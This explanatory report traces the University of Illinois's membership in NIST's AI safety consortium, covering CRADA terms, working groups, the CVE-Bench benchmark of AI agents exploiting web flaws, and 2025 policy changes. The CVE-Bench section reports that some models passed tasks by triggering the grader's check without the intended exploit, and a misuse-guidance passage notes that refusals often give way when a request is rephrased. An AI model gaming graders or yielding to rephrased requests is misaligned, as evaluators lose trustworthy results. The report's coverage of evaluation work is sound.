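# The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium

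## What the consortium was and what membership required

The AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) was a group of more than 200 companies, universities, nonprofits and government bodies that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought together in February 2024 to develop ways of measuring and testing artificial intelligence. The Information and Intelligence Group, a research group in the Grainger College of Engineering at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, is a member. NIST still listed it in October 2026, by which time the consortium had become the NIST AI Consortium.

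### The institute and its orders

NIST is the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. In January 2023 it released the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that want to manage the risks of their AI systems. Managing a risk usually requires measuring it first, and NIST itself said that methods for evaluating AI systems still needed work.

To address that gap, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce a set of guidelines, with a deadline of 26 July 2024. NIST had to extend its risk framework to generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video) and write secure-development practices for such models. It also had to start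 work on benchmarks for capabilities that could do harm, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity, help provide test environments, and write guidelines for red-teaming, which the White House defined as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In practice, a team plays the attacker and tries to draw out harmful or discriminatory output, or behaviour that the developers did not foresee.

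Unlike the voluntary framework, the red-teaming guidelines would be binding on some companies. The same order required companies developing the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the federal government, and once NIST had issued its guidance, the reported tests had to follow it. Until the Department of Commerce chose another threshold, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Whoever helped NIST write the guidance could therefore influence what the largest developers would have to test for.

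On 1 November 2023 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that it would set up the AI Safety Institute at NIST to lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models" (*At the Direction of President Biden*). The consortium followed a day later. NIST (2023) called it a core element of the institute and said it would "rely heavily" on industry and other outside groups to carry out the president's assignments.

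### How an organisation got in

NIST opened applications on 2 November 2023 with *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a two-page notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Each applicant sent a letter of interest describing the role it would play, the expertise it would bring, and the products, services, data or other technical capabilities it would use. NIST listed 17 areas of expertise it wanted, including red-teaming, AI measurement, psychometrics and economic analysis. An organisation could also offer models or data, infrastructure for joint projects, or rooms for visiting researchers and workshops.

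NIST said it would choose among complete letters on a first come, first served basis. It gave 2 December 2023 as the date for letters in its press release, but it promised in the notice to accept them on an ongoing basis, and they kept arriving well after that date. In its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), NIST counted more than 600 letters by 15 January 2024. (The page gives the start of the count as November 2024, an obvious error for 2023.) NIST then stopped accepting new letters and told applicants that they would hear whether it had selected or declined them.

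NIST received more than 600 letters, and the consortium started with a little over 200 members, or roughly one for every three letters. NIST kept the remaining applicants eligible after the first cohort joined, so this ratio is not quite an acceptance rate. The notice's only scoring criteria are completeness, order of arrival and the ability to contribute, so an outsider cannot tell from it why one university got in early and another did not.

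Each selected organisation had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST. If the law barred an organisation from signing a CRADA, NIST could, at its discretion, write a separate agreement.

NIST (2024) dated its first member list 7 February 2024, and Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo announced the consortium the next day, 101 days into the president's 270-day deadline. The list includes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, the New York Public Library, the information technology office of the State of Kansas, and a few dozen universities and university centres. NIST marked five entries "Provisional Member" without explaining the label. It described the consortium as "the largest collection of test and evaluation teams established to date".

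### What members signed

A CRADA is a contract under which an outside organisation does research with a federal laboratory. Under the U.S. Code, both sides may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment or intellectual property, but only the outside partner may contribute money. The law also keeps CRADAs separate from procurement contracts, so a member of AISIC was neither selling NIST a service nor receiving a grant from it.

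NIST's model CRADA for the consortium, dated December 2023, set a membership fee of $1,000 a year. NIST gave members no money. The fee is negligible for a bank or a chipmaker, and even a university department often spends more to send one person to a conference. The larger commitment was labour, because every member had to make an intellectual contribution and could not join by paying the fee alone.

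Each member also had to take part in at least one of the working groups, initially five, into which NIST divided the research. NIST had the final say on assignments, so a laboratory that applied because of its work on watermarking could argue for a place in the group on AI-generated content but had no contractual right to one.

The clause on inventions is the one a university lawyer would least expect. The law ordinarily requires the federal laboratory to ensure that a CRADA partner can keep title to anything its own employees invent alone, and the government normally receives a free licence to use it. The partner also gets the option of a licence to inventions made by the laboratory's staff. AISIC members gave up these rights, and any invention made in the consortium's research went into the public domain, free for anyone to use, including competitors.

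NIST's 2026 agreement for a food-testing consortium has a public-domain clause nearly identical to AISIC's, and its wording shows how a contract can set aside a right that Congress told laboratories to protect. The member acknowledges that NIST offered it a licence to the government's share of any invention, and it "affirmatively declines" the offer. Both sides then agree not to seek patents. The food agreement also nearly repeats AISIC's clauses on publication and amendments, which suggests that these are NIST's usual consortium terms and have little to do with AI.

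Giving inventions away makes sense because a test method is most useful as a standard when everybody can run it, and a patent held by one member would get in the way. A university that licenses its researchers' inventions loses a possible source of income, but there is little loss for a company that wants a common test for its products.

Under the model CRADA, a member could publish its own results separately only after NIST and the consortium had published the combined findings of all the members. In the food agreement, this restriction covers data that a member or NIST first produces under the consortium's research plan, as well as reports that the member receives through the consortium. NIST gives members at least 30 days to check the collective paper for proprietary information, and a member's later paper has to mention the consortium. NIST had promised in the Federal Register that AISIC's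 work would be "open and transparent". The publication clause is compatible with that promise, but it means that results are first published jointly, at the end of the work.

The agreement also excluded national-security testing of specific models. A member could help develop a general method for testing whether an AI system gives useful help to someone planning a cyberattack, but running that test on a particular company's model for national-security purposes fell outside the consortium. The AI Safety Institute's best-known purpose was to evaluate the most advanced models, but membership of AISIC did not by itself give a university a part in the security side of that work.

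NIST could also propose changes to the terms and end the agreement of any member that did not sign them. The food agreement explains that NIST offers every member the same changes and requires all of them to accept, so that it never has to manage 200 different contracts. This leaves a single university with little to bargain with except its departure. In 2026, NIST sent draft amendments to all original members with active agreements, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*.

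The model agreement ran to 15 January 2029, exactly five years after NIST's count of letters ended. The end date was fixed, so organisations that signed later had shorter memberships.

### A university that signed in March 2024

A hypothetical university that signed on 1 March 2024 and stayed to the end on the original terms would be a member for about four years and ten and a half months. If it paid on signing and on each anniversary, it would make five payments totaling $5,000, the last in March 2028. Billing by calendar year could add a sixth payment for the first two weeks of 2029. The university would receive no money from NIST.

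Suppose the university's researchers join a working group and spend the autumn of 2024 comparing two ways of red-teaming a language model, as part of the consortium's research plan. Any new red-teaming technique they invent during the work would belong to everyone. By December they have a clear result, which outside the consortium they would write up over the winter and send to a conference. As members, they have to wait until the collective results come out. If that happens in September 2025, the university can publish its own data from that month, but if it takes until 2027, a doctoral student who began the project in 2024 might have graduated before the paper can be published.

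The same researchers could still publish any work they did outside the research plan. A red-teaming paper based on their own data and funded by their own grant would not be a consortium result, and the food agreement explicitly gives NIST no rights in intellectual property created before the agreement or independently of it. In practice, when the same three people study the same question inside and outside the consortium, they need to keep careful track of where their data came from.

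### What this meant for a research group

Academic research groups pay their students and staff largely from grants, and they win new grants partly on the strength of their papers. In the short run, AISIC's terms didn't help them pay people or publish papers. Paying for staff time is the larger problem. The Rice Thresher (2024), Rice University's student newspaper, quoted an estimate that about 10 people from Rice's member institute would take part. If each gave two hours a week for 50 weeks, Rice would contribute 1,000 hours a year on top of the $1,000 fee. The university or a funder whose grant allows such work has to pay for those hours.

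Universities did receive federal money for this kind of research, some of it from NIST, but not through the consortium. The University of Maryland took part in AISIC through two centres. One of them, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, started in 2023 with a $20 million grant from the National Science Foundation and NIST. That figure comes from the university's *UMD Joins National Consortium Dedicated to Improving AI Trustworthiness and Safety*. A centre with that much funding can spare people for a working group much more easily than a professor with a few students can.

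Under these terms, a small group would do best to bring finished work to the consortium, such as a benchmark it had already published or a method it had already tested, and to keep new, publishable research out. It could then argue for the finished work in the working group without restricting new results or putting a student's thesis at risk. This is an inference from the incentives, and a group with secure funding might well choose otherwise, because a method that NIST adopts can reach far more users than most papers do. These incentives also mean that a member could meet its obligations and leave few public traces. A signed agreement shows only that an organisation promised to contribute, so evidence of what it contributed has to come from named people, working-group documents or published results.

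## How the University of Illinois took part

### The announcement and the member lists

The Grainger College of Engineering announced on 14 May 2024 that its Information and Intelligence Group had joined AISIC (*Grainger Engineering's Information and Intelligence group announces participation in Department of Commerce*, 2024). It said that Illinois had "joined as a provisional member" on 8 February, the day the consortium launched. However, NIST's inaugural member list, dated 7 February, does not include the university, the college or the group. NIST's list as updated on 20 October 2026 includes "University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Information and Intelligence Group".

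The university and NIST therefore agree that Illinois is a member and on which group takes part, but Illinois's status in February 2024 is unclear. NIST marked five organisations as provisional on the inaugural list: the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the Coalition for Health AI, Lucid Privacy Group, Stability AI and Thomson Reuters. If Illinois was also provisional then, NIST should have marked it too.

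No source gives the reason for the gap. It might be only one day, if NIST closed its list on 7 February and admitted Illinois on the 8th. Illinois may also still have been completing the paperwork at the launch, and the college may later have counted its membership from that date. That would help explain why the college waited 96 days to announce it, though the delay could have other causes. Or NIST may have left Illinois out by mistake. The inaugural list contains at least one error, since the nonprofit Humane Intelligence appears on it twice, under B and under H.

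The college doesn't define "provisional", and NIST's list has no definition of it. A natural guess is that NIST had selected these organisations but they had not yet signed their agreements. That fits reasonably well with what happened to the five. The Coalition for Health AI and Thomson Reuters (now listed as West Publishing Corporation) are on the October 2026 list, and the other three are not. But this is weak evidence, because many members without the label also left, and because NIST marks nobody as provisional on the 2026 list and may just have stopped using the term.

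The announcement and the two lists don't give the more important date, when the university signed its CRADA, the contract that made it a member with duties. When NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026, it told existing members that they did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment. The October 2026 list shows that NIST counted Illinois as a member, but not whether the university had accepted the new terms, because the list doesn't separate members that had signed from those that had not.

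### The Information and Intelligence Group

The group works mainly on the theory of information systems. The University of Illinois says the group's research extends information theory (the mathematics of how much information a system can store or transmit), signal processing, queuing theory and learning theory. The group studies computation in many forms, including artificial intelligence, collective intelligence, brains, nanoscale devices and blockchain, and applies its results to food production, public health, education, epigenetics and the discovery of new materials. On its neuroscience pages, the university says the group aims to find "fundamental limits, optimal designs, and principled practical implementations of information ...".

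This programme is broader and more mathematical than testing chatbots. It could still be useful to a measurement agency, because test designers need to know how much they can learn about a system from a limited number of trials. It is unknown whether the group offered NIST that kind of help.

Lav Varshney, a professor in the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering and the Coordinated Science Laboratory, led the group when it joined. In the Grainger College of Engineering's announcement, he called it "a perfect fit" for the consortium because it was interdisciplinary and its collaborative approach produced foundational and ethically sound AI research. He also said the group wanted to contribute to public policy and help build AI "in a socially responsible way". Varshney was also affiliated with the university's Institute of Government and Public Affairs.

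These reasons for wanting to join give little idea of what the group would do as a member. Illinois's letter of interest to NIST would contain much of that information, but the college did not quote or summarise it.

Varshney has since left Illinois. Stony Brook University announced on 5 June 2025, in *Varshney Named Inaugural Director of Stony Brook AI Innovation Institute*, that he would lead its new campus-wide institute after a national search. Long Island Business News, in *Lav Varshney named director of AI3 at Stony Brook*, gave 1 August as the effective date, and Stony Brook later said he arrived at the start of the autumn term. Its faculty directory describes him as "previously on the faculty" of Illinois. The group's website appears to be out of date, as it still names Varshney as the leader and its *People* page lists him as an associate professor at Illinois.

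Under NIST's July 2026 guidance, only legal entities can join the consortium, and each member's CRADA must name everyone who contributes, even people who help with the research but never deal with NIST. A research group inside a college is normally not a legal entity, so the university itself probably signed the agreement, and the membership would then have stayed at Illinois when Varshney left. Stony Brook is not on NIST's October 2026 list.

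Each member also has a principal investigator, whom NIST describes as the "primary point of contact for research activities". For Illinois this was presumably Varshney, although neither the college nor NIST publicly gave him that title. NIST told members not to sign the 2026 amendment if it carried an outdated investigator's name, but to ask for a corrected draft. If Varshney was the investigator, Illinois should have named a successor before signing. NIST's member list doesn't include investigators, and the group's site lists no leader other than Varshney, so it's unclear who, if anyone, has taken over.

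Replacing the rest of a team takes longer. NIST planned to process changes to project teams only after it finished the current round of amendments, and a new team member cannot take part until NIST returns a signed amendment naming that person. A group that had lost its leader and some of its students could stay on the member list for months with few people allowed to take part.

Illinois's working group is also unknown. The college's announcement mentions neither a working group nor a project team. A search found nothing linking Illinois to any of the six task groups of 2026. NIST does not credit the Illinois group with any report, data set or test in its member list or task group descriptions.

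One can infer very little from this silence about the period since the 2026 amendment. The amended CRADA gives members a fixed statement about their collaboration with NIST, and NIST tells them to make no further public statements, though they may repost its announcements and submit opinion pieces for clearance. A member that follows these rules can't announce which task group it has joined. The silence between 2024 and early 2026 is a little more informative, since Rice University's student newspaper reported in 2024 roughly how many people Rice expected to take part. Even then, a group could have attended every meeting without anyone writing about it.

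### A separate agreement with CAISI

On 27 March 2026, NIST gave its outside advisory committee a presentation on its AI work that listed the University of Illinois separately from the consortium (NIST, 2026). One slide covered the partnerships of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Under the heading "CRADAs and DTAs", the slide listed METR, Scale AI, RAND, SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon, "University of Illinois", CSIS "and more", followed by "plus 290+ organizations via the AI Consortium CRADA".

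The "plus" indicates that the organisations listed by name have their own agreements with CAISI. METR, Scale AI, RAND and Carnegie Mellon are also on the consortium's October 2026 member list, but SecureBio and CSIS are not, so an organisation evidently does not have to be a member to have a separate agreement.

NIST did not spell out "DTA" on the slide, but it probably stands for data transfer agreement, a contract that sets the terms on which one organisation may use another's data. Because NIST put both types of contract in one row, the slide doesn't show which type the University of Illinois holds. NIST also didn't name a project, researcher, starting date or campus, and the University of Illinois System has universities in Urbana-Champaign, Chicago and Springfield.

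According to the slide, the general purpose of such agreements is to provide CAISI with private benchmarks and with proprietary data for tracking the spread of AI, and to let it share benchmarks it has improved. CAISI gets access to AI companies' models before release through separate memoranda of understanding with leading developers. The University of Illinois would therefore supply benchmarks or data, or receive improved benchmarks. CAISI has announced at least one such CRADA, with the nonprofit OpenMined, but NIST's list of CAISI news has no item on Illinois.

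### CVE-Bench

CAISI is known to have used one piece of Illinois work, a cybersecurity benchmark from the laboratory of computer scientist Daniel Kang. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents can exploit real flaws in web applications. An agent is a language model that uses software tools and works through many steps on its own. Most earlier tests used short pieces of code or "capture the flag" puzzles, which are training exercises for security professionals and may be a poor guide to attacks on real software.

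CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Kang's group took 40 of these flaws from the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs. All 40 were published in May and June 2024, affect free and open-source web applications, and have a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. Twelve are in systems for managing website content, and seven are in AI or machine-learning software.

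For each flaw, the researchers built an isolated copy of the vulnerable application and reproduced a working attack to make sure the task was solvable. This took between 5 and 24 hours per flaw, or between 200 and 960 hours for the whole set. An agent succeeds if it causes any of eight kinds of damage, such as gaining an administrator's access, and a program checks the result. In one version of the test the agent receives the published description of the flaw, and in the other it has to find a flaw without help.

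The first agents did badly. Zhu and colleagues tested three agent designs built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and reported a best result of 13% of the flaws without a description and 25% with one. Kang (2025) gave lower figures, about 10% and 15%, in *CVE-Bench*, a talk that May. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper on cybersecurity agents, includes a much higher score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on the original benchmark in February 2026.

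CAISI used CVE-Bench in its evaluations of AI models. In November 2025, it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the model's scores beside those of six others. Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 each solved about two thirds of the CVE-Bench tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking solved about half, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss solved 42%, and three DeepSeek models solved between 27% and 37%.

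These scores are not comparable with the ones from Illinois, because CAISI ran its own version. CAISI described it as a non-public set that combined some of the public tasks with private ones, and published an analysis of 15 tasks from it. Private tasks have an advantage, since a model can't have seen their solutions in its training data. But if the Kimi evaluation used the same 15 tasks, each was worth 6.7 percentage points, and the one-point difference between Opus 4 and GPT-5 is too small to be meaningful.

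CAISI also found that several models, including Opus 4, had passed some tasks by producing the effect the grading program checked for without exploiting the intended flaw. Kang's group had found similar problems in the public version. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang tightened the grading and reported that agents' success rates fell by up to 32.5% as a result. CAISI said it planned to adopt their changes but did not say whether the Kimi scores already reflected them, so some of those scores may be a little too high.

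By 2026 CAISI was using cybersecurity tests other than CVE-Bench. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that April used nine other benchmarks, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with its British counterpart used one from Carnegie Mellon. CAISI gave no reason for the change. It may be that CVE-Bench no longer separates the best models well, since they score around 90% on it.

CVE-Bench is the obvious candidate for what the University of Illinois's agreement with CAISI covers. CAISI holds a private version of an Illinois benchmark, and the March 2026 slide describes agreements for obtaining private benchmarks and sharing improved ones. The two sides had also worked together before. Zhu and colleagues thanked the US AI Safety Institute "for their contributions to the development of the benchmark", and Kang said in his talk that the group had shared the benchmark with the American and British institutes,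 OpenAI and Anthropic.

Still, no source connects the benchmark to the agreement. Kang's group put the public tasks on GitHub, where CAISI could use them without a contract, and CAISI may have written the private tasks itself. NIST said in September 2025, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, that CAISI had built some private benchmarks with "academic institutions", but did not name them. The agreement could just as well concern a different project or a different campus.

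There is less reason to connect CVE-Bench with the consortium. Kang's laboratory belongs to the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science, whereas Varshney's post was in electrical and computer engineering, and it is unknown whether Illinois's consortium CRADA named anyone from Kang's team. Zhu and colleagues credited Open Philanthropy and the Schmidt Sciences Foundation for funding and did not acknowledge the consortium. They also published under their own names in March 2025, whereas AISIC's terms would have required members to wait for the joint results before publishing consortium research separately. Most likely, an Illinois laboratory developed CVE-Bench outside the consortium, with some help from the AI Safety Institute.

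## The working groups and what academic members contributed

NIST divided the consortium's research among five working groups: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, wrote in *AI Innovation Lab* (2024) that the groups would "sustain, scale, and implement" elements of President Biden's executive order. The groups' titles match tasks that the order gave NIST.

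In November 2023 NIST's Kamie Roberts and Reva Schwartz originally proposed four groups in their part of the slides for *A USAISI Workshop*, with red-teaming as part of capability evaluation. The fourth, on society and technology, would have worked on standards and on putting the AI Risk Management Framework into practice. By the following February NIST had dropped that group, given red-teaming its own group and added one on safety and security, as the law firm summary *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Husch Blackwell, 2024) shows. Several universities had offered social scientists, who now had no obvious group to join.

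NIST expected the groups to share information, do research together, evaluate prototypes and produce results such as guidelines, benchmarks, tools and test environments.

### The five groups and NIST's documents

The group on risk management for generative AI had the clearest assignment. The executive order required a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative models, and NIST approved this companion, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), on 25 July 2024, one day before the deadline. NIST calls it the Generative AI Profile, or NIST AI 600-1, for short. It defines 12 risks, including leaks of personal data, easier access to information about weapons, and confabulation (false statements that a model presents with confidence), and then suggests actions over about 35 pages.

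NIST covered risks for which it saw existing evidence and left out speculative risks from future systems. On biological weapons, for example, it cited research finding that the language models of the time gave attackers little more help than a search engine did.

In the acknowledgments, NIST thanked its staff, guest researchers and "the community", including its Generative AI Public Working Group, an open online forum it had started in June 2023. NIST mentioned the consortium in a general paragraph about its AI work but did not credit it with any part of the profile. The public group concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, and NIST said this was why the suggested actions mainly address those four subjects.

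The synthetic content group worked on how to label, trace and detect material that AI has generated or altered. NIST published the corresponding report, NIST AI 100-4, in November 2024. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST, 2024) surveys two families of methods. Provenance tracking records where content came from, either in a watermark inside the pixels or words or in metadata attached to the file. Detection methods look for such a record or for other signs that AI produced the content. Publishers can combine watermarks and metadata. A robust hidden watermark is likely to survive as an image moves between platforms, and signed metadata gives more information if it is still attached.

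NIST warned that researchers had not fully examined how well many of the methods work and that most might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. A genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context, and a label that confirms its origin might then make people trust it too much. NIST again thanked "the community", its staff and guest researchers, but this time did not name the public working group or the consortium.

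*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, or NIST AI 800-1, covers parts of what the order had asked for on capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security, including guidelines on managing the safety and security of dual-use foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that could be very good at tasks that threaten security or public safety.

The first draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (July 2024) set seven objectives. Developers should anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan for those risks, prevent theft of the model, measure the risks, manage them before release, watch for misuse afterwards and be open about what they did. For the first objective, a developer lists threat profiles, each specifying an attacker, a harmful task and the capability the attacker would need. It then estimates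 the capabilities of its planned model from those of similar existing models. For the second, the developer decides how much risk it would accept for each profile. The institute added that if the available safeguards are insufficient, it may be appropriate not to develop the model.

The institute also explained why red-teaming can make a model seem safer than it is. Real attackers may spend more time than the testers or have expertise and equipment the testers lack, and a fully realistic test could be dangerous or unethical. In the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025), the institute noted that models trained to decline harmful requests often comply when someone rephrases them.

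Neither draft lists acknowledgments in its table of contents. NIST said on its web page about the evaluation and red-teaming assignment that the Generative AI Public Working Group had supported the work, and it linked the first draft to that assignment. The guidance was still an active draft in August 2025, according to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024, updated March 2026).

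For capability evaluations, the closest match is the second draft's appendix on ways to measure misuse risk. NIST also announced its own evaluation programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, in May 2024. The working group is not known to have published a benchmark.

### How members could influence the documents

Consortium members had little time to shape the first drafts. NIST posted drafts of the Generative AI Profile and the synthetic content report on 29 April 2024, 81 days after it launched the consortium. It had asked the public for information in December 2023 and closed that request in February, so it had much of its raw material before the working groups could have done any research. Members had more time to influence the final versions, but by then anyone could comment.

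Some members used that public route. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights nonprofit, described itself as "an active member" of the consortium in its comments on the second draft of the misuse guidance (CDT, 2025). It was responding to the institute's general call for comments, which was also open to non-members.

Public comments seem to have worked reasonably well. SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, asked the institute in September 2024 to pay more attention to open models, cover companies other than the original developers, and judge each model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists changes on all three points in the second draft. NIST attributed the improvements to comments from more than 70 experts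 in industry, academia and civil society, but did not say how many belonged to the consortium. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, also reported that NIST had adopted many of the recommendations in its public response.

SIIA also wanted the institute to "engage closely with Consortium Task Force 5.1" before it finished the guidance. Judging by its number, this was probably a smaller team within the fifth working group, on safety and security, and SIIA evidently thought it had the right expertise. But SIIA would have had little reason to ask if the institute had already worked closely with the team on the draft. Abbate and Lekas, who wrote the letter, also urged the institute elsewhere to let the consortium "develop, red-team, and fine tune the draft". NIST did not mention the consortium when it announced the second draft, so it is unclear whether it took this advice.

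White, Malaika and colleagues, writing for LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's organisation for open-source AI, reported that people from its community had joined all five working groups to contribute to discussions and "planned deliverables", which they did not identify.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* provides the best evidence of what members produced. Members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland, ten months after the launch. They presented findings on a voluntary template for organisations to report how they manage risks under the Generative AI Profile. They also presented assessments of safeguards against deliberate misuse, and work on how to evaluate whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. NIST did not say which of the more than 290 members did this work.

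The reporting template may help explain why NIST did not credit the consortium in the profile. Members were working out how organisations could use a document NIST had already published. This fits Tabassi's description of the groups as a way to implement the president's order. If this was their main role, acknowledgments in the original documents are a poor measure of their work.

Of the members' work, that on chemical and biological security can be linked most closely to a published text. In October 2024, the institute asked the public for information on the subject in *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (NIST, 2024). In December, members presented their conclusions on measuring capabilities, modelling threats and designing evaluations. The second draft of the misuse guidance followed in January 2025, with a new 16-page appendix on chemical and biological misuse.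 Members' work could well have gone into the appendix, but the institute also had public comments to use and did not say where the material came from. The work was useful enough for NIST to restart the consortium's Chemical and Biological Security Task Group in 2026.

### What universities promised and what they did

The University at Albany offered its Center for Advanced Red Teaming, founded in 2019, which had run exercises on four continents. In *UAlbany Partners on New U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (Nolan, 2024), the centre's director, Brandon Behlendorf, said the centre looked forward to "helping build the standards for red teaming AI". The offer was specific, and the centre already did red teaming, though mostly outside AI.

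Albany's other promises were much less specific. It listed four areas where its researchers would help, including benchmarks for harmful capabilities and the availability of test environments. All four repeat, nearly word for word, a list NIST showed at its November 2023 workshop, so they reveal what NIST wanted but very little about what Albany planned to do. No NIST document discussed here credits Albany with a red-teaming standard or method.

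Maryland has the strongest documented record of the five universities considered here. Two of its centres led its participation: the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) and ARLIS, a research laboratory that works for the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. ARLIS said it would help coordinate policy and methods for AI assurance across the federal government. According to the University of Maryland, TRAILS faculty had already sent NIST detailed responses to a request that followed the executive order. The responses covered subjects such as how to involve affected people in designing AI systems.

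That contribution appears to have been a response to the public request for information, which did not require membership. Maryland was also the site of the December 2024 plenary. NIST had invited applicants to offer rooms for workshops, so hosting may have counted as a contribution, but NIST did not say who provided the venue. The university also said that its CRADA allowed the "seamless transfer of funding" between the government and the campus, although under a CRADA, money can go only to the government.

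Rice's estimate of about 10 participants came from Lydia Kavraki, the director of its Ken Kennedy Institute. In *Rice joins new federal AI Safety Institute Consortium*, Hsia (2024) also quoted her as saying that NIST had invited the institute's members to join "key NIST committees" that would shape its recommendations. Fred Oswald, a Rice psychologist who sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, had recommended the institute to NIST. Rice's access therefore sounds better than that of a university that had only sent in a letter, but these details date from March 2024, when the work had barely begun.

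The University of South Carolina listed eight participants, six from engineering and one each from journalism and law, with the computer scientist Biplav Srivastava as principal investigator. This list is better evidence of participation than an estimate, because someone could ask any of the eight what they did. But the university did not link them to working groups or to any results.

The University of Southern California also named a leader, Yolanda Gil. Its engineering school quoted her as saying that the university had contributed to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (USC Viterbi, 2024). NIST released that framework more than a year before the consortium began, so a university could contribute to NIST's AI work without being a consortium member.

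### How much membership meant

A sceptic could reasonably conclude that membership was mainly symbolic. Universities issued press releases in early 2024, often repeating NIST's wording, and none of the cases above includes a later result credited to the consortium. NIST drafted its main documents too early for the working groups to have much effect on the first versions. When it revised the misuse guidance, it credited public comments, which organisations could submit without paying the fee or signing anything.

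Members may instead have done useful work that outsiders can't see. The agreement's rule that joint results come first would explain the lack of separate university papers. NIST also seldom names outside organisations in its acknowledgments, so the absence of Albany or Rice means little. The plenary shows that some members had produced findings by December 2024.

However, the publication rule explains only why members were silent. NIST was free to credit the consortium as a whole, as it credited the public working group in the Generative AI Profile, but it did not do so in the profile or the synthetic content report. It also did not cite a joint paper when it announced the plenary. The consortium probably had little influence on the profile and the report, at least as a channel separate from public consultation.

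There is a much stronger case that members made hidden contributions to the work on chemical and biological risks, the reporting template and safeguards, but probably only a minority of members did most of that work. If each of the three projects involved 20 organisations, with no overlap, that would be 60 of about 290 members, or roughly one in five. The true number could be higher or lower, but a university's name on the member list is weak evidence that it took part.

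## How the consortium was changed in 2025 and 2026

### The repeal and the amended agreement

President Trump repealed Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. In its 2023 notice, NIST had described the consortium as "in service of the priorities and taskings" of that order, so the repeal removed much of the consortium's stated purpose. The repeal did not end the consortium, whose members had contracts with NIST that ran to January 2029.

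On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, he wanted to rid AI development of "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas". He also ordered a review of existing AI policies for obstacles to innovation and asked for a plan within 180 days to keep the United States ahead in AI.

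NIST sent consortium members an amended CRADA in early March 2025. WIRED reported on the changes, and *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) summarised them a few weeks later. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It also told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The earlier agreement had encouraged members to help identify discriminatory behaviour in AI models.

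Biometric Update described a broader change, saying NIST had told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. Smith's version is more likely to be accurate, because all three terms were on the list of 17 areas of expertise in NIST's 2023 notice, and NIST could have just deleted them from the equivalent list in the agreement. That would not have banned work on fairness, since a member could still have offered a fairness test as a testing method. But NIST could end the agreement of any member that refused an amendment, so members could not count on keeping their original agreements.

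### The dispute over "ideological bias"

The administration's main argument was economic. It regarded many Biden-era policies as restrictions that slowed American companies, and it wanted to remove them to strengthen competitiveness and national security.

The Trump administration also objected to some of the values it saw in AI models. The accounts of the March amendment do not define "ideological bias", but Trump explained what he meant that July, when he signed an order on the AI models that federal agencies buy. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said (Michigan Public, 2025). The order's examples of partisan bias included diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism". The order placed no duties on consortium members.

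Smith, who directs a responsible AI programme at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that bias is a measurable defect. She and her colleagues had compared how ChatGPT responded to ten varieties of English. When people wrote in varieties other than standard American or British English, the model's comprehension was 9% lower, and its responses were 25% more demeaning and 15% more condescending. In another study, she and other colleagues asked image generators for pictures of financial analysts. Only 16% of the images included women, who hold about 44% of those jobs in the United States.

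More than 200 researchers made a similar case in an open letter released on 21 March 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*. *Affirming the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*, as the letter is titled, says that AI can worsen discrimination and that governments need to put guardrails in place. The first claim is scientific and has a lot of research behind it, but someone could accept all of that research and still reject the second, which is a judgement about policy.

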